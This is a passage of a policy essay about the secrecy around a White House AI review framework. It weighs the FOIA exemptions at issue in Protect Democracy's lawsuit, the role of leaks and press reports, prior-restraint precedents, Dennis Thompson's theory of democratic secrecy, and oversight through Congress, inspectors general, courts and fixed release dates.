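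Protect Democracy still has a serious reason for wanting the names. It worries that donors could get better treatment, and its request cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. It has shown no evidence that any company bought early access, but nobody can check without knowing who got it. The government could address much of this concern by publishing the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and by letting an independent official compare the names with the criteria.

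The government can also reasonably withhold the draft executive order. It includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and lawyers give franker advice when they don't expect it to be published. But citizens need to know what legal authority the government finally relied on, and officials could state that in a paragraph without releasing the advice.

The case for withholding the framework is weaker. Some passages may deserve protection, such as a description of how officials guard an unreleased model. But Exemption 1 applies only to information that the government has properly classified, and in August a White House official told Axios that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's case depends heavily on that remark, but the official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the framework later. President Obama's 2009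 order on classified information allowed later classification even after a FOIA request, under strict conditions.

The other two exemptions also fit the framework awkwardly. The 2015 Act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, but the government wrote this document itself. Exemption 5 protects drafts so that officials can argue freely, but it generally does not protect a policy once an agency has adopted it, even if the agency expects to revise it. The exemption can also cover communications with the president and his close advisers, including final documents, which may be the government's best argument. But officials went through the framework with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in August, which makes it harder to argue that the document was confidential between the president and his staff.

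### What reporters found out

Almost everything the public knows about the framework's contents came from reporters. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 3 August the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The next day, Axios described which models it covered and how the government would hold them during a review. A day later, the Daily Signal reported that officials were considering whether to extend it to open models. After 12 weeks, a FOIA request and a lawsuit had produced less information than these reports.

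Reporters also revealed that officials had told CAISI, the government's testing unit, to pause its public reports, and that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from Britain's testers. Reporters obtained the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic within four days. In each case officials had either said nothing or given an incomplete account.

Leaks are a poor substitute for the document, though. The people who described the framework mostly worked for companies with an interest in how the public saw it. They also disagreed about it. Some told the Daily Signal that officials had given the industry little guidance, while others said this was because the framework would change with the technology. An article reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* judged from the leaks that the framework seemed to miss many of the main concerns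 about AI safety. But the framework may cover concerns that nobody thought to mention to a reporter.

Mistakes in early reports can also spread. The complaint states as fact that the Commerce Department's directive led to the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's models "within ninety minutes". According to one unnamed source, 90 minutes was the deadline that officials set by phone. Users kept their access for hours after it passed. Publishing official records on the first day would make such errors easier to correct.

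### The right to publish and the right to know

American law does far more to protect a newspaper that has obtained a secret than to help it obtain one. In a 1974 speech, Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart said that the Constitution "is neither a Freedom of Information Act nor an Official Secrets Act". He meant that the Constitution doesn't force the government to hand over its secrets, but generally doesn't let the government punish the press for discovering them either.

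The protection is strongest against prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. In June 1971 the New York Times began printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied. The Nixon administration persuaded a court to halt the series after three instalments. The Supreme Court lifted the ban on 30 June by six votes to three, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying it. Justice Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

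In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, fearing that the article could help another country build the bomb. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case. The magazine then published the article. The case is a weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on the ban. It still shows that a judge may stop publication of technical details that could help kill a great many people, and that a ban achieves little if other people can work out the same details.

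If a newspaper obtained the seven-page framework, a court would therefore be unlikely to stop it from printing the review procedures. The NSA's test tasks would be a harder case, because if they contained working attacks on software that hospitals were still using, publishing them could cause damage as direct and immediate as Stewart required.

Whether classifying AI research would be a prior restraint depends largely on whose research it is. The government can classify the results of its own tests and hold employees and contractors to the secrecy agreements they sign. It has much less power over a privately funded university researcher. The judge in the Progressive case could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen produces it. There is no equivalent statute for AI. If Congress passed one, and officials used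 it to stop independent researchers from publishing, courts would probably treat that as a prior restraint. The government might win if it were suppressing a recipe for a biological weapon, but it would have great difficulty defending a ban on papers about how to train models more cheaply.

The right to obtain information is much weaker. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a broadcaster sought to inspect a county jail, and the Supreme Court declined to give the press a constitutional right of access to information the government controls. FOIA creates a statutory right of access, but Congress can narrow it, and it doesn't cover every government body. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that the National Security Council, which advises the president, is not an agency under FOIA. A White House that wanted to shield a framework from FOIA requests could try to keep the only copies at the Council.

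People who leak documents face more legal risk than those who publish them. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg under the Espionage Act, and he avoided a verdict only because a judge dismissed the case over government misconduct. An official who gave a reporter an unclassified framework would mainly risk her job, but if the framework is classified, she could go to prison. So the claim in the October letter may discourage leaks whether or not a judge accepts it.

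### Could the public approve the secrecy?

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson addressed a problem that neither kind of right solves. Citizens in a democracy must be able to judge what their government does, and they need details to do so. But some policies they would want, such as undercover policing, fail if officials describe them fully.

Thompson answers that officials may legitimately keep a policy or process secret if the decision to keep it secret is public, so that people can debate and approve it. For example, a city council can openly decide whether its police may use unmarked cars, for which crimes and for how long, without announcing where the cars are. Residents who dislike the rule can vote the council out.

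The classified tests come fairly close to meeting this standard. The executive order, which anyone can read, said that the tests would be classified and what they were for. No legislature voted on this, but Congress could change the policy.

The framework does much worse. The order did not say that the framework would be secret. The public learned of the secrecy from an unnamed official, who gave no real reason for it. Officials have never published a rule stating which parts they will withhold, why, or until when, so the public has no rule to approve.

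The government can answer that Congress debated and passed FOIA's exemptions, which anyone can read, so if the framework falls within them, the public has in a sense already approved the secrecy. This argument is good for a customer list, because citizens can tell clearly enough from Exemption 4 what kind of information officials may withhold. It is less convincing for rules that companies are expected to follow, since few people who supported an exemption for national security would have expected it to cover the procedure for releasing a commercial product. The argument also works only if the exemptions apply, and so far only the agencies claiming them have said they do.

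### Who else could check

Under Thompson's standard, someone still has to check that officials follow the rule they announced. According to the complaint, Congress has not seen the framework either. If the public can't see it, several other people could be allowed to.

Legislators with security clearance can question officials and cut a programme's budget. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff worked through more than six million pages of CIA records on torture, and in 2014 the committee published a long summary despite the agency's resistance. But members who learn something in secret may be unable to use it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public learned in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had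 been collecting the phone records of millions of people, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. Cleared legislators overseeing the AI framework would need permission to tell the public at least whether officials were following their own criteria.

An inspector general, a watchdog inside a department, can read files that outsiders can't request. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's secret applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser. The judges who approved the applications had not noticed these problems. But a president can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not give the inspectors general their jobs back.

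Judges are harder to remove, and FOIA lets them read withheld documents in private. This worked well in a case like Protect Democracy's, in which the Justice Department claimed that a 2019 memo about the Mueller investigation was protected advice on a decision the attorney general had yet to make. Judge Amy Berman Jackson read the memo in 2021, concluded that the attorney general had already decided, and ordered its release. An appeals court agreed. But judges do not always read the documents. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a fatal plane crash, though the justices had not read it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed no important military secrets. A judge could read the seven pages of the AI framework in an hour, and could release the harmless parts.

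All these people have to know what to look for, and often only an insider can tell them. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained through official channels about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told legislators it existed, and they then obtained it. The channel worked because the inspector general was willing to turn a deep secret into a shallow one, and Trump dismissed him the following year. An employee who believed that officials had chosen trusted partners corruptly could use a similar channel, but one who merely thought the public should read the framework would have little protection, because whistleblower laws mostly cover disclosures of wrongdoing or danger.

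When information has a fixed release date, its disclosure doesn't depend on an insider brave enough to leak it. The Federal Reserve publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings three weeks later, so its members can argue in private but still have to answer for their decision soon afterwards. A fixed date works only if the people who would prefer to postpone it are bound by it. A 1992 law required the government to release its remaining records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 unless the president certified that disclosure would do harm. President Trump and then President Biden used this exception to postpone the release of thousands of records for years.

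For trusted partners, the date could be the day a model goes on general sale. The partners would then no longer have privileged access for a spy to steal, although the companies would still want to protect their customer lists. The government could settle that by allowing early access only to organisations that agree to have their names published. Others could wait for the public release.
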